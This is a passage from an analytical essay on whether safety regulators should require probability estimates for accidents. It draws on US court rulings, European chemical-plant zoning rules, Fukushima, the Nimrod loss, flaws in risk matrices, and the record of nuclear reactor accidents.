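| EPA chemical rule | No | The EPA, for the worst case | No |
| British offshore rules, 1992 | Yes, in numbers | The regulations, which require QRA | In effect, for the refuge |
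| British offshore rules, 2015 | Yes, but words can be enough | The company, with HSE's guidance | Only as part of HSE's overall judgement |
| American launch rules | Yes, in numbers | The company, within the FAA's rules | Yes |
| Part 53 | Probably, to produce the risk metrics | The company, if the NRC accepts its choice | Yes, but the rule gives no figure |

### What American courts have decided

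Judges have also considered what a public body must know about probability before it acts. In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the Supreme Court struck down a new limit on workers' exposure to benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had cut the limit from 10 parts per million to 1 without showing how much harm 10 parts per million did. It reasoned that no level was known to be safe, so the limit should be as low as industry could manage.

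Justice Stevens, writing for four of the nine justices, held that the agency first had to find that the existing exposure posed a significant risk. He wrote that a one in a billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour significant. The agency did not have to calculate an exact probability, and it could make cautious assumptions when the science was uncertain, but it had to show that a significant risk was more likely than not. A fifth justice agreed with the result for a different reason. Justice Marshall, dissenting with three others, objected that under this approach workers would bear the risk when scientists could not yet estimate it.

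The NRC approved a storage facility for used fuel at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California without considering the environmental effects of a terrorist attack. One of its reasons was that nobody could determine the probability of an attack, so the analysis would be meaningless. In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (2006), a federal appeals court rejected that reason. The court reasoned that the NRC could study the consequences of an attack without a precise probability, and that the NRC did not think the risk insignificant, since it was already ordering plants to improve their security. Another appeals court reached the opposite result in a similar case in 2009, so the law is not settled nationwide.

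In *New York v. NRC* (2012), a US appeals court held that an agency must consider both the probability and the consequences of a harm, unless the probability is effectively zero. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had concluded that used fuel could safely stay at reactor sites for decades after the reactors closed. One danger was that a storage pool would lose its water and the fuel would catch fire. The NRC had relied on the low probability of such a fire without examining its consequences. The court also found that the NRC had not properly considered what would happen if the country never built a permanent repository. The NRC stopped issuing final reactor licences for about two years while it redid the work.

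All three decisions bind agencies, not licensees, so they don't require a company to put a probability in its safety case. They also don't prevent a regulator from requiring one. The first interpreted a law on workplace health. The other two applied the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions but does not forbid harmful decisions. In 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer much more to agencies when they review such studies, so a court might be less demanding of the NRC today.

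An agency that has to consider how likely an accident is has a reason to require an estimate from the licensee, which usually has the drawings and maintenance records. The Atomic Energy Act allows the NRC to ask applicants for whatever information it considers necessary. The *New York* decision also counts against accepting a low frequency alone, since the court wanted to know what would happen if the unlikely fire broke out.

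The benzene case shows that the side with the burden of proof can lose for lack of an estimate. The agency has that burden when it imposes a new limit on an existing activity, but the company has it when it asks for permission to do something hazardous. A regulator with the power to license can therefore act on much weaker evidence of danger than one that has to justify each new rule. This matters most for new technologies, where neither side has good estimates.

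### Duties that nobody knows how to meet

Some opponents of a duty to estimate argue that demanding an estimate nobody knows how to make would be unlawful, or at least unfair. The NRC heard versions of this argument during the consultation on Part 53. Hybrid Power Technologies argued that the law did not require anyone to analyse accidents worse than the most severe design-basis ones. The NRC replied that its authority extended to such accidents and that its existing rules already covered them. Romney Duffey pointed out that licensees had to show that their computer models were valid for the conditions in the reactor. He argued that this would be impossible for the first reactor of its kind because the data would not exist. The NRC answered that a licensee should not support its case with a model it cannot validate, although extra defences can make up for some other uncertainties.

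Gurdziel argued that there was too little operating experience with new reactors for a probabilistic risk assessment to be useful. The NRC replied that if nobody understands what could go wrong with a reactor, how often and with what results, this "would rightly present a fundamental challenge" to licensing it under any rules. The difficulty of estimating risk may therefore be a reason to withhold permission rather than to accept a safety case without an estimate.

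American courts do not automatically excuse companies from rules they cannot meet. In *Union Electric v. EPA* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a power company could not overturn an air pollution plan by arguing that compliance was technically or economically infeasible, because Congress had meant to force companies to develop better equipment or close. But judges are less tolerant when a rule penalises people for something outside their control. Congress had required oil refiners to use a new kind of biofuel in quantities that the EPA set each year by predicting how much would be produced. The EPA deliberately predicted high to encourage the producers, but for two years they made no fuel that counted towards the requirement. In *American Petroleum Institute v. EPA* (2013), an appeals court struck down the next prediction because refiners would be penalised for the producers' failure.

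Unlike the refiners, a company that wants to build a new reactor but cannot produce the estimate pays no penalty; it does not get the licence. The complaint of unfairness is stronger when a regulator imposes the duty on plants that are already running, because their owners invested under other rules. Regulators can reduce this unfairness by giving owners time to comply. Safety cases for existing North Sea platforms had to be accepted by November 1995, three years after the offshore regulations were made.

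The objection is also stronger against some of the three powers than others. A company can nearly always meet a duty to give its best estimate, provided that the regulator accepts a wide range. When a rocket has flown fewer than twice, for example, the FAA requires the company to base its estimate of the chance of failure on the record of earlier rockets that other companies developed and launched in similar circumstances. This usually gives a high figure, because new rockets often fail, but the company can base later estimates increasingly on its own flights as they accumulate. The method would be less helpful for a technology with no similar predecessors, but it shows that a regulator can require an estimate before the company has data of its own.

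A duty to use a particular method is more vulnerable because the method may need data that do not exist. The company can then comply only by inventing them, and the regulator gets a number that looks better founded than it is. The NRC avoids this by accepting other systematic evaluations, but this leaves applicants unsure what it will accept.

A limit on risk, unlike a duty to estimate it, can amount to a ban when the risk is very uncertain. Suppose a regulator requires companies to show that a new kind of plant will cause a disaster less than once in a million years, but the best honest estimate is "between once in a hundred years and once in a billion". A company that gives this estimate has met its duty to estimate but cannot show that it meets the limit. If the law puts the burden of proof on the company, the regulator is entitled to refuse the application. Every other applicant with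 the same technology would fail for the same reason. A legislature may well want a ban until more is known, but saying so would be fairer to companies than letting each of them find out by applying.

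## Whether consequence arguments contain unstated probabilities

Several of these rules let a company leave event probabilities out of its safety case. Supporters of probabilities reply that such a company still relies on them without stating them, because whoever chooses which accidents to analyse is already judging which are likely enough to matter. If this is always true, every consequence argument contains unstated probabilities, and regulators might as well ask for them.

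### How an accident becomes "credible"

*Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* defines the worst credible accident in its glossary as "the largest accident considered to be not improbable", and the worst case accident as the largest one that is theoretically possible. The two differ only in a judgement of likelihood.

That judgement can decide whether people may live near a plant. Suppose the company with the chlorine tank judges that a full release, lethal up to 1.5 kilometres away, is not credible. It treats a snapped filling hose as the worst credible accident and calculates that the gas would be lethal only up to 300 metres away. The houses at 400 metres now look safe. The company has not mentioned a probability, but its conclusion depends on its belief that the tank will hardly ever rupture.

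Whether an accident is "reasonably foreseeable" depends on both how likely it is and whether anyone has thought of it. Anyone can foresee an airliner crashing into the tank, so a rule that covers "reasonably foreseeable" accidents has to leave out some that people can foresee but consider too rare. It also leaves out accidents nobody has thought of, however often they might happen.

Nuclear regulators call an accident "practically eliminated" when a new plant need not be able to survive it. Under the International Atomic Energy Agency's design standard, as in ONR's draft, an accident qualifies if it is physically impossible, or if experts are highly confident that it is extremely unlikely. The first test needs no probability, since a steam explosion, for example, cannot happen where there is no water. The second test is explicitly about likelihood, but the Western European Nuclear Regulators'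 Association does not let a licensee pass it merely by calculating a frequency below a general cut-off. The licensee must also identify design features that prevent the accident.

Sometimes the regulator states the cut-off. ONR's cut-off for deterministic analysis is about once in 100,000 years, so a British licensee needs at least a rough estimate of how often faults occur before it can decide which ones to analyse without using frequencies.

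Likelihood plays a similar part in deciding what people may build near chemical plants. Christou, Gyenes and Struckl (2011), in *Risk assessment in support to land-use planning in Europe*, found that European countries using consequence-based methods drop scenarios they believe to be extremely infrequent. The paper calls this practice unsystematic but essential, because planning for every conceivable accident could stop all building near the plants. Basta, Struckl and Christou (2008), in *Implementing Art.12 of the Seveso II Directive*, report that European guidance sorts accidents by likelihood. It recommends using the more likely ones to design the plant, less likely ones to decide where people may build, and the least likely to prepare for emergencies.

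But an analyst can also exclude an accident for other reasons. In 2007, Finnish officials were drafting rules under which a company could disregard an accident only if it showed that it could always prevent the accident. Showing that the accident was rare would not be enough. Few safeguards work every time, however, so an official who accepts one as certain to work is probably treating a small chance of failure as zero.

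### Zones around chemical plants

The Netherlands, Germany and France have dealt with likelihood in different ways when deciding how far homes should be from hazardous sites.

Since 2004, Dutch law has prohibited homes, schools and hospitals in places where a person who was always present and unprotected would have more than a 1 in 1,000,000 chance per year of dying in an accident at a nearby plant. To find this boundary, an analyst multiplies the frequency of each possible accident by the chance that it would kill someone at a given spot, then adds the results. Since 2008, the government has required everyone to use the same software, so that two companies with the same plant should get the same answer.

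The Dutch also have targets for how often accidents kill many people at once. An accident that kills more than 10 people should happen less than once in 100,000 years, and one that kills more than 100, less than once in 10 million. An accident with ten times as many deaths must be 100 times as rare, which is stricter than Farmer's line. These targets guide local authorities but do not bind them. In 2024 a new planning law kept the limit of 1 in 1,000,000 and added zones based on how far fires, explosions and toxic clouds could harm people indoors, so the Dutch now use consequences alongside probabilities.

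German planners have traditionally relied on distances between plants and homes. Under guidance published in 2005, a planner who does not yet know the details of a new plant keeps homes 200, 500, 900 or 1,500 metres away, depending on the chemical, with 1,500 metres for chlorine. According to *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU*, these distances assume that the chemical leaks through a hole of 490 square millimetres, about 25 millimetres across, in average weather with a wind of 3 metres a second. Homes must be far enough away that nearly everyone could breathe the diluted gas for an hour without lasting harm.

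Basta and colleagues report Germany's reasons for not using probabilities. German plants must use state-of-the-art safety technology, which should make the risk outside the site negligible, so distance from the plant is an additional protection. But 20 tonnes of chlorine could kill many people, so the risk can be negligible only if a large release is very unlikely. German regulators also separate failures that a company can "reasonably exclude" from those it cannot, without giving a frequency for either.

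The size of the hole also reflects experience of what usually goes wrong. *Die Leitfäden KAS 18 und KAS 32* (2015), a German presentation on the guidance, explains that the size was chosen "pragmatically", from an assumed leak duration and the amounts released in past incidents recorded in a national database. The choice also assumed that equipment in chemical plants would leak before it broke. A tank that burst without warning would release its contents much faster than one leaking through a 25-millimetre hole.

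It is possible to work out what such a choice implies. For an existing plant, a German planner can calculate a distance from local details and may be able to justify a hole as small as 80 square millimetres. Suppose this gives 600 metres for the chlorine tank, and the planner allows homes at 700 metres. If the whole tank burst, suppose that someone at 700 metres would have a 1 in 5 chance of dying, allowing for the wind often blowing the other way. To meet the Dutch limit there, the tank would have to burst less than

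0.000001 ÷ 0.2 = 0.000005

times a year, or once in 200,000 years. The German planner need not believe this or even have thought about it. The calculation gives the belief that would justify allowing the homes if the planner also accepted the Dutch limit.

Arguments about "hidden probabilities" often confuse a planner's judgement of likelihood with the risk that residents face. A planner who excludes an accident because it is rare has judged its likelihood and could be asked to state that judgement. A planner who follows a rule may have made no such judgement, but residents still face a risk. That risk differs from site to site, because two plants with the same chemical get the same separation distance in Germany even if one leaks ten times as often.

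French planners used to take the worst accident they considered credible and draw two zones, one where it could kill people and a wider one where it could injure them permanently. On 21 September 2001, a store of waste ammonium nitrate exploded at the AZF fertiliser factory in Toulouse, killing about 30 people and injuring at least 2,000. The company's safety studies had not used such an accident as a basis for planning. After the explosion, a 2003 law and detailed rules in 2005 added likelihood to the planning method.

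French companies now put each accident into one of five frequency classes, from A (more than once in 100 years) to E (less than once in 100,000 years). Officials then map how severe the effects would be at each place and how often they would occur, counting ten accidents in class E as one in class D. Near the most hazardous sites, the authorities can forbid new homes and, in the worst zones, expropriate existing ones. The classes are a compromise. Christou and colleagues point out that a frequency between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 is much easier to defend than exactly 3.64 in a million.

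France still leaves some accidents off the planning map, but the role of likelihood in excluding them is now explicit. An accident in class E can be left off if enough reliable barriers or passive safeguards protect against it, although emergency planners must still consider it.

The methods also give companies different incentives. Suppose the company makes the chlorine tank 100 times less likely to rupture, without changing how much gas a rupture would release. Under the Dutch rules, the risk at the nearest houses would fall from 1 in 100,000 a year to 1 in 10 million, which is below the limit. The standard German distance would still be 1,500 metres. The company would therefore have more reason to prevent ruptures under the Dutch method, but Dutch residents would also rely more on the company to estimate the improvement correctly.

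### One ammonia store, two kinds of zone

Risø, a Danish national laboratory, reported in 2002 on a project in which seven European teams analysed the same ammonia store. Most of them calculated distances both for the consequence-based method that France then used and for the Dutch risk-based one:

| Boundary of the zone | Average distance | Range among teams |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of people would die if a pressurised tank burst | 1,484 m | 570–3,800 m |
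| 1% of people would die if a tank on a delivery ship burst | 4,690 m | 65–10,000 m |
| Yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,179 m | 820–1,676 m |
| Yearly risk of death of 1 in 100,000 | 615 m | 125–1,310 m |

A planner using the averages would forbid homes within about 1.2 kilometres under the Dutch limit for new plants. Under the old French method, the distance would be about 1.5 kilometres if the worst credible accident was a burst pressurised tank, and 4.7 kilometres if it was a burst tank on a ship. Whether the ship accident was credible would therefore matter more than which method the planner used. The teams estimated that the ship's tank would burst anywhere from about once in 17,500 years to once in 4 million, so they might well have disagreed about whether to include it.

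This supports the claim that likelihood enters consequence arguments through the choice of accidents. It is weaker evidence that the Dutch method is better, because Risø's report notes that the teams' calculations could differ by more than the two methods did. For the burst pressurised tank, one team's distance was nearly seven times another's, even though the calculation required no frequencies. The project also found that probabilistic and deterministic approaches could rank hazards completely differently, mainly because the deterministic analysts counted barriers without considering how often they would fail.

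Different methods can produce similar maps. *Benchmark study for a flammable liquid depot* (Lenoble, Kooi and Antoine, 2011) applied the new French rules and the Dutch rules to an imaginary fuel depot. The two countries considered different accidents but would have forbidden new buildings in nearly the same area. France would also have expropriated one isolated house, which the Netherlands had no formal requirement to do. *An international comparison of four quantitative risk assessment approaches* (Gooijer, Cornil and Lenoble, 2011) found similar safety distances when it applied British, French, Dutch and Walloon methods to an imaginary plant for liquefied petroleum gas. But all these methods used likelihood in some form, so their agreement does not show that a planner can safely leave it out.

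### The tsunami at Fukushima

The design-basis tsunami for the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant was the largest that its operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had to show the plant could withstand. When the government approved the first reactor in 1966, the design-basis height was about 3.1 metres, which a tsunami from Chile had reached at a nearby port in 1960. TEPCO later raised it to 5.7 metres and then to 6.1, using a method from Japan's society of civil engineers. The main reactor buildings stood 10 metres above the sea. In March 2011 the water around them reached about 15 metres.

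A licensee that designs for the highest wave on record assumes, without calculating a probability, that a higher wave is unlikely during the plant's life. A few decades of records from a port are poor evidence for this. The later method relied mainly on known historical earthquakes. No comparable earthquake was known in the part of the ocean trench off Fukushima, so TEPCO did not include one there in its calculation.

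In 2002 a Japanese government committee concluded that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, and put the chance of one somewhere along it at about 20% within 30 years. In 2008 TEPCO modelled such an earthquake off Fukushima and calculated a wave of up to 15.7 metres at the plant. It asked the civil engineers to study the question further and did not build new defences in the meantime.

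Reuters reported in 2011 that TEPCO's engineers had also estimated, on their most pessimistic assumptions, about a 10% chance that a tsunami would test or exceed the plant's defences within 50 years, or roughly once in 475 years. By comparison, ONR expects British licensees to design for natural hazards so severe that they occur only once in 10,000 years.

Supporters of probabilities can fairly cite Fukushima as a case where the limits of a deterministic analysis hid a poor judgement of likelihood. But the company had estimates that could have exposed the mistake, and it did not act on them. Simply requiring it to state a probability might not have changed this. A regulator who required the plant to withstand a once-in-10,000-years tsunami, and checked the calculation, would have had grounds to demand a higher wall or waterproof generators. A regulator could also have demanded waterproof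 generators without using any probability, by asking what would happen if the water rose higher than expected.

### The Nimrod's "improbable" leaks

At Fukushima, the choice of which accident to consider implied a judgement about likelihood. In the Nimrod safety case, the analysts stated that judgement explicitly with the word "improbable", but did not check it against the record of fuel leaks.

Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, traced this to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for more than thirty years. People working on the safety case therefore treated it as paperwork to confirm what they already believed. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, finished its work with about 40% of the hazards still open and about 30% unclassified. Fuel had most probably caught fire on a duct that had been in the aircraft for decades. The duct carried very hot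 air from the engines and was close to a place where leaking fuel could collect.

The belief that the Nimrod was safe was a judgement of likelihood, and thirty years of flying were some evidence for it. But the analysts did not ask how often fuel had leaked, how often it had come near the duct, or whether the lack of fires so far was due to good design or luck. A deterministic analysis could have worked better than the label "improbable", because an analyst who assumed that fuel leaked and asked what it would touch would have found the duct without knowing how often leaks happened. The Nimrod case is therefore strong evidence against unsupported labels like "improbable", but weaker evidence against consequence arguments.

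### What readers understand by "unlikely"

A company that uses a word for likelihood, such as "unlikely", at least admits that it is making a judgement, but readers may disagree about what that judgement is.

In 1951, Sherman Kent, who ran the office that wrote American intelligence estimates, found that colleagues who had agreed on a phrase meant different probabilities by it. The office had reported a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia that year. Kent meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, their answers ranged from 80 to 20 against an attack to 80 to 20 in favour.

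David Budescu and colleagues have since tested the phrases that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses for probabilities, such as "very unlikely", which it defines as below 10%. In a study published in 2014, they gave people in 24 countries sentences from the panel's reports and asked what probability each one conveyed. The answers were generally closer to 50% than the panel intended, so readers took "very unlikely" to mean a higher probability than the panel did. When the sentence gave the numerical range beside the phrase, the answers were closer to the official meaning, though many readers still gave different figures.

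Adam Harris and Adam Corner found in 2011 that people assigned a higher probability to the same phrase when it described a more severe outcome. An "unlikely" explosion may therefore sound more probable than an "unlikely" carpet stain. This is a problem for safety cases because the company uses the same word for hazards of very different severity.

Most people in these experiments were not safety engineers, and an inspector who uses the same scale every day may read it more consistently. But in the ammonia project, Risø's researchers found that expert teams disagreed about the meaning of "likely event" and "catastrophic event", and several had no fixed definitions and chose new categories for each job. If the regulator defines each word as a range of frequencies, the company gives a rough probability when it uses one.

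### How risk matrices can rank hazards wrongly

Companies often combine such words in a risk matrix. A matrix hides how several hazards in a low band add up, and it can also put two hazards in the wrong order. Louis Anthony Cox, an American risk analyst, proved in 2008 that this misordering can happen even when every hazard is in the right box.

Take a matrix whose bands each cover a factor of ten, and two invented hazards:

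| Hazard | Frequency | Deaths | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hose failure | 1 in 9,000 a year | 11 | 0.0012 |
| Tank rupture | 1 in 11,000 a year | 90 | 0.0082 |

Both hazards fall in the band for 10 to 100 deaths. The hose failure's frequency is just above the boundary of 1 in 10,000 a year, and the tank rupture's is just below it. The matrix therefore ranks the hose failure higher, although the tank rupture would kill about seven times as many people on average.

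A finer grid would make such mistakes smaller but could not remove them. On a graph of probability against harm, hazards with the same expected loss lie on a curve. The boxes of a matrix have straight sides parallel to the axes, so the curve must cut through some boxes, and those boxes can contain hazards from both sides of the curve.

Cox also showed that a matrix can do worse than tossing a coin. Suppose probability and harm both run from 0 to 1, with the line between "low" and "high" at 0.5. A hazard that is low on both counts as low risk, and one that is high on only one counts as medium. Now suppose that worse hazards are less probable, so that for every hazard the two numbers add up to 0.75:

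- A hazard with a probability of 0.65 and a harm of 0.10 rates as medium. Its expected loss is 0.065.
- A hazard with a probability of 0.375 and a harm of 0.375 rates as low. Its expected loss is about 0.141.

The matrix puts the two hazards in the wrong order, and it would do so for any such pair. When two numbers have a fixed sum, their product is largest when they are equal, but the matrix rates hazards with nearly equal numbers as low. It therefore does worse on these pairs than a coin toss, which would be right half the time.

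Cox chose this example to be as bad as possible. When probability and harm are unrelated, a matrix usually does better than chance. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains the proof, points out that ranking errors become more likely when probability falls as harm rises. This is the usual pattern in industry, where small leaks are much more common than burst tanks. The proof also measures risk as probability times harm, a measure that Kaplan and Garrick rejected. Someone who cares more about large accidents would rank the hazards differently, but would usually place the tank rupture even higher.

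Authorities can partly correct for the matrix's flaws with extra rules, such as the French rule that counts ten accidents in one class as one in the next. When deciding whether an existing plant may keep operating, French officials also generally allow no more than five accidents in the boxes just short of unacceptable. These rules address how the risks of separate accidents add up, but the matrix can still misrank two hazards near a boundary.

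### Where a bound hides nothing

In the examples so far, somebody had excluded an accident or labelled it as unlikely. A company that analyses the worst physically possible accident has not excluded anything. If even that accident would do no serious harm, as with the training reactor running at a tenth of a watt, its frequency does not matter.

Bounds of this kind exist where something other than safety equipment limits the harm. A site cannot release more of a poison than it has, and a radioactive source cannot give off more radiation than its contents allow. For explosives, the distance at which a blast reaches a given pressure grows roughly with the cube root of the amount, so eight times as much explosive only about doubles the distance. A planner who knows the largest possible amount can calculate a distance that holds regardless of what causes the explosion.

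The limit has to be physical, though, and many apparent bounds depend on people obeying a rule. In May 2000 a fireworks depot exploded in a residential district of Enschede in the Netherlands, killing 23 people. Investigators found that the company had stored more fireworks, and more powerful ones, than its licence allowed. Anyone who had calculated a safe distance from the licensed amounts would have been assuming, without stating it, that nobody would break the licence. A storeroom too small to hold a dangerous quantity would have been a better bound.

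To give a bound, the calculation also has to use pessimistic values throughout. German distances assume average weather, so on a still night the same leak could harm people further away. The teams analysing the ammonia store got distances from 570 to 3,800 metres for one burst tank, so a regulator would have to use a distance near the top of that range or find out which teams were wrong.

Supporters of probabilities can reply that some doubt always remains, since the company may have miscounted its stock or misunderstood the chemistry. They are right, but the doubt is about whether the argument is correct, and estimating how often the tank ruptures would not reduce it. The regulator would do better to inspect the stock and have someone else repeat the calculation.

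Consequence arguments based on "worst credible" accidents usually contain unstated probabilities, but those based on true physical bounds do not, so the claim that all consequence arguments merely hide probabilities is too strong. Some arguments fall between these two kinds because they rely on a barrier, such as a containment building, to limit the harm. A company that assumes the building will hold has made an unstated judgement about how often the building fails, because the harm is bounded only if the building always works.

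### When harm has no useful upper limit

For some hazards, the amount of material is a poor guide to the possible harm. A laboratory can calculate the most people that a gram of poison could kill, but it cannot do the same for a gram of a virus that spreads between people, because one infected worker could start an epidemic. The only certain limit is the world's population, which does not help a regulator decide whether the laboratory may open.

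Such a laboratory cannot argue that its worst case is tolerable. If it argues that its barriers will keep the virus in, the regulator needs to know how reliable the barriers are. It could also argue that the virus would not spread far, but this limits the worst case only if the biology is certain. If the laboratory instead considers nothing worse than the worst "credible" outbreak, it may leave out most of the risk.

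Suppose that accidents killing at least 1,000 people happen once in 100 years, and that accidents ten times as large are always ten times as rare. Accidents killing between 1,000 and 10,000 people then cause about 23 deaths a year on average. Those killing between 10,000 and 100,000 cause about as many, and so on up to the world's population of about 8 billion, for a total of about 170 deaths a year. Accidents killing a million or more happen only once in 100,000 years, but they account for about 100 of those deaths. An analyst who disregarded them as too rare would miss nearly 60% of the expected harm.

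If accidents ten times as large were instead about 32 times as rare, as on Farmer's line, those killing a million or more would account for only about 3%, and the cut-off would matter much less. Judging how much it matters therefore requires knowing how quickly accidents become rarer as they get larger, and there may be no records of very large accidents to show this.

This is also a problem for supporters of probabilities, because requiring a number will not produce a reliable one if nobody can estimate how rare the largest accidents are. But it does not help their opponents, because a consequence argument that sets no limit on the harm also depends on how rare those accidents are. The regulator can reduce the possible harm, for example by allowing only a weakened virus that cannot spread. Otherwise it must refuse permission or accept a risk that it cannot measure well.

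### Evidence that would settle the question

To test how often judgements of likelihood determine which accidents a company analyses, researchers could list the accidents that companies considered but dropped from their safety cases, with the reasons. The safety cases would contain many hidden probabilities if companies usually dropped accidents as "not credible", and few if most of the dropped accidents were physically impossible or could not cause serious harm.

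Written reasons can mislead, so the researchers could also ask independent engineers to estimate the frequency of every accident, without telling them which ones the company had dropped. If the dropped accidents were consistently rarer than retained accidents that would do the same harm, the company was probably selecting by likelihood, whatever its stated method. Otherwise, the company might have been following habit or leaving out accidents that were expensive to prevent, which a regulator would also want to know. There is already some evidence of deliberate selection by likelihood. *Reference criteria for the identification of accident scenarios* (Tugnoli, Gyenes and colleagues, 2013) proposes frequency as one of three criteria for choosing accidents to use in planning.

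It would be harder to show that stating the judgement makes people safer. Researchers could check whether the safety case written before each serious accident omitted it, gave it a low frequency, or relied on defences that failed. If a high share of the accidents were omitted, that would support broader lists and physical bounds. If companies had often listed the accident but called it improbable when their own records suggested otherwise, as with the Nimrod's fuel leaks, that would support requiring a frequency that someone can check.

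## How accurate estimates of accident probability have been

A regulator who requires a frequency needs to know how far to trust it. Researchers have tested such estimates by asking separate teams to analyse the same plant and by comparing predictions with the accidents that followed. Teams that agree may all have made the same mistake, but if their answers differ a thousandfold, most of them must be badly wrong.

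### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

ASSURANCE, the European ammonia project described earlier, ran from 1998 to 2001. Its seven teams came from six countries and included Britain's HSE. They all received the same documents about a real plant and could question its staff. Six estimated frequencies, while the seventh only counted barriers.

Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002), in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*, report that the six teams' estimates differed enormously. One team expected one ten-inch pipe to break once in 2,500 years, while another team expected the same pipe to break once in 50 million years. Estimates for the arm that unloads road tankers ranged from one failure in 270 years to one in nearly 7 million years.

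Much of this disagreement came from the teams' assumptions and choice of data rather than from how pipes break. One team considered 10 metres of the ten-inch pipe and others considered 900. Some assumed the pipe was in use all year, and one assumed it was in use for 20 hours. The teams took failure rates from different databases, and sometimes took different numbers from the same database. They also disagreed about whether to include causes such as damage from outside.

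The project therefore fixed the pipe lengths, hours of use and numbers of deliveries, and the teams calculated again. The table gives the highest estimate divided by the lowest for six of the eleven accidents they compared:

| Accident | First attempt | After agreeing on the basic facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-inch pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| Twenty-inch pipe breaks | 100 | 15 |
| Pressurised tank bursts | 26 | 33 |
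| Ship's unloading arm fails | 1,400 | 620 |
| Road tanker's unloading arm fails | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Road tanker bursts | 150 | 3,100 |

Lauridsen and colleagues describe the remaining differences as mostly a factor of 10 to 100. That is a fair description for the pipes, but estimates for four of the eleven accidents still differed by a factor of more than 100.

One team's estimate accounted for most of the disagreement about the road tanker's arm. The team considered four causes: the arm breaking, the lorry moving by accident, a defective joint and a badly made connection. It could find data only for the first, so it guessed the others, and those guesses made up most of its estimate. Lauridsen and colleagues call this estimate exceptionally pessimistic. But lorries sometimes drive off while still connected, so a team that left this out may have been too optimistic.

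The teams agreed more closely on which accidents were more likely. In the first round, four of the six thought the ship's unloading arm was the most likely to fail, and all six ranked a bursting road tanker among the least likely accidents. Even so, one team's estimate for the tanker rose more than 600-fold in the second round, moving it from last to fourth in that team's ranking.

Estimates this uncertain can still settle some decisions. The project invented a dense population around the plant, and teams estimated how many people an accident expected once in 100,000 years might kill. Their estimates ranged from 20 to 2,000 deaths. The Dutch target for accidents of that frequency is 10, so every team that did the calculation found that the plant would miss it.

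Researchers can check calculations of an accident's consequences against experiments, but nobody can run similar experiments to find out how often a well-made tank bursts. ADMLC's *Jack Rabbit III* reports that 21 groups from North America and Europe recently modelled two sets of trials in which scientists had released ammonia outdoors. Some predictions differed from the measured concentrations by a factor of 10 or even 100, and groups that used the same model usually got different answers. But most models did acceptably well when the groups gave them suitable inputs.

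### Counting reactor accidents

Nuclear reactors have run for long enough to provide a partial test of accuracy. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, counted eight accidents that damaged the cores of commercial reactors up to the end of 2012. Two were at Saint-Laurent in France, three at Fukushima Daiichi, and one each at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Greifswald in East Germany. Other researchers have counted differently, as Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) of the NRC show in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*. The table combines counts from both works:

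| What the researcher counts | Accidents | Reactor-years | One accident per |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boiling-water reactors with containments like Fukushima's | 3 | 1,900 | 630 reactor-years |
| All reactors that ever supplied a grid, including experimental ones | 11 | 14,400 | 1,300 |
| Commercial reactors, with Fukushima as three accidents | 8 | 15,247 | 1,900 |
| Commercial reactors, with Fukushima as one accident | 6 | 15,247 | 2,500 |
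| Only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, as one accident each | 3 | 15,247 | 5,100 |
| American light-water reactors | 1 | 3,840 | 3,800 |

The highest rate is eight times the lowest. Which accidents to count depends partly on what the researcher wants to know. Only 50 kilograms of fuel melted in the first Saint-Laurent accident, so someone studying large releases would leave it out. Raju counts Fukushima as three accidents because each of the three reactors also adds to the total of reactor-years. But one tsunami caused all three meltdowns, so they are weaker evidence against a prediction than three unrelated accidents would be. Rose and Sweeting discuss the same problem in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* ranks accidents by cost instead of official severity and covers the whole nuclear fuel cycle, which yields more than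 three times as many accidents.

All the rates in the table are higher than the 1 in 20,000 that Rasmussen's team estimated in WASH-1400. If every reactor in the world had suffered core damage at that rate, 15,247 reactor-years would have produced 0.76 accidents on average. The chance of six or more would have been about 1 in 7,000.

Rasmussen's team studied two American reactors and did not claim to describe Soviet or French ones. At the predicted rate of 1 accident in 20,000 reactor-years, the 3,840 American reactor-years would have produced 0.19 accidents on average, with about a 17% chance of at least one. The American record of one accident is therefore a little worse than predicted, but it hardly refutes the prediction. Siu and colleagues calculate that this record is compatible with rates from about 1 in 1,250 to 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year.

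Raju tested Westinghouse's estimate that its AP1000 reactor would suffer core damage about once in 2 million years. He assumed that accidents happen independently at a constant rate, treated all rates as equally plausible at first, and then used the accident record to revise this. He calculated that the chance of the true rate being as low as Westinghouse's figure was less than 1 in a billion billion, even when he counted Fukushima as a single accident. When he allowed for reactors having become safer over time, the chance was still only about 1 in a trillion.

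This is strong evidence against the claim that reactors in general are that safe, but much weaker evidence about the AP1000, because none was running in 2012. Raju also assumed that safety had improved at most 50-fold since the first commercial reactors. Westinghouse's figure is about 1,000 times lower than the historical rate, so this assumption almost guaranteed that he would reject the figure. However, the main evidence for a 1,000-fold improvement is the kind of calculation he was questioning.

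Siu and colleagues object to using worldwide averages because reactors differ and change over time. Estimates for American boiling-water reactors alone differ by a factor of about 20, and operators have changed their plants after accidents and after earlier PRAs. This is a good reason not to base a particular plant's license on the world average, but a weaker reason to ignore the accident record when asking whether the industry's estimates are too low overall.

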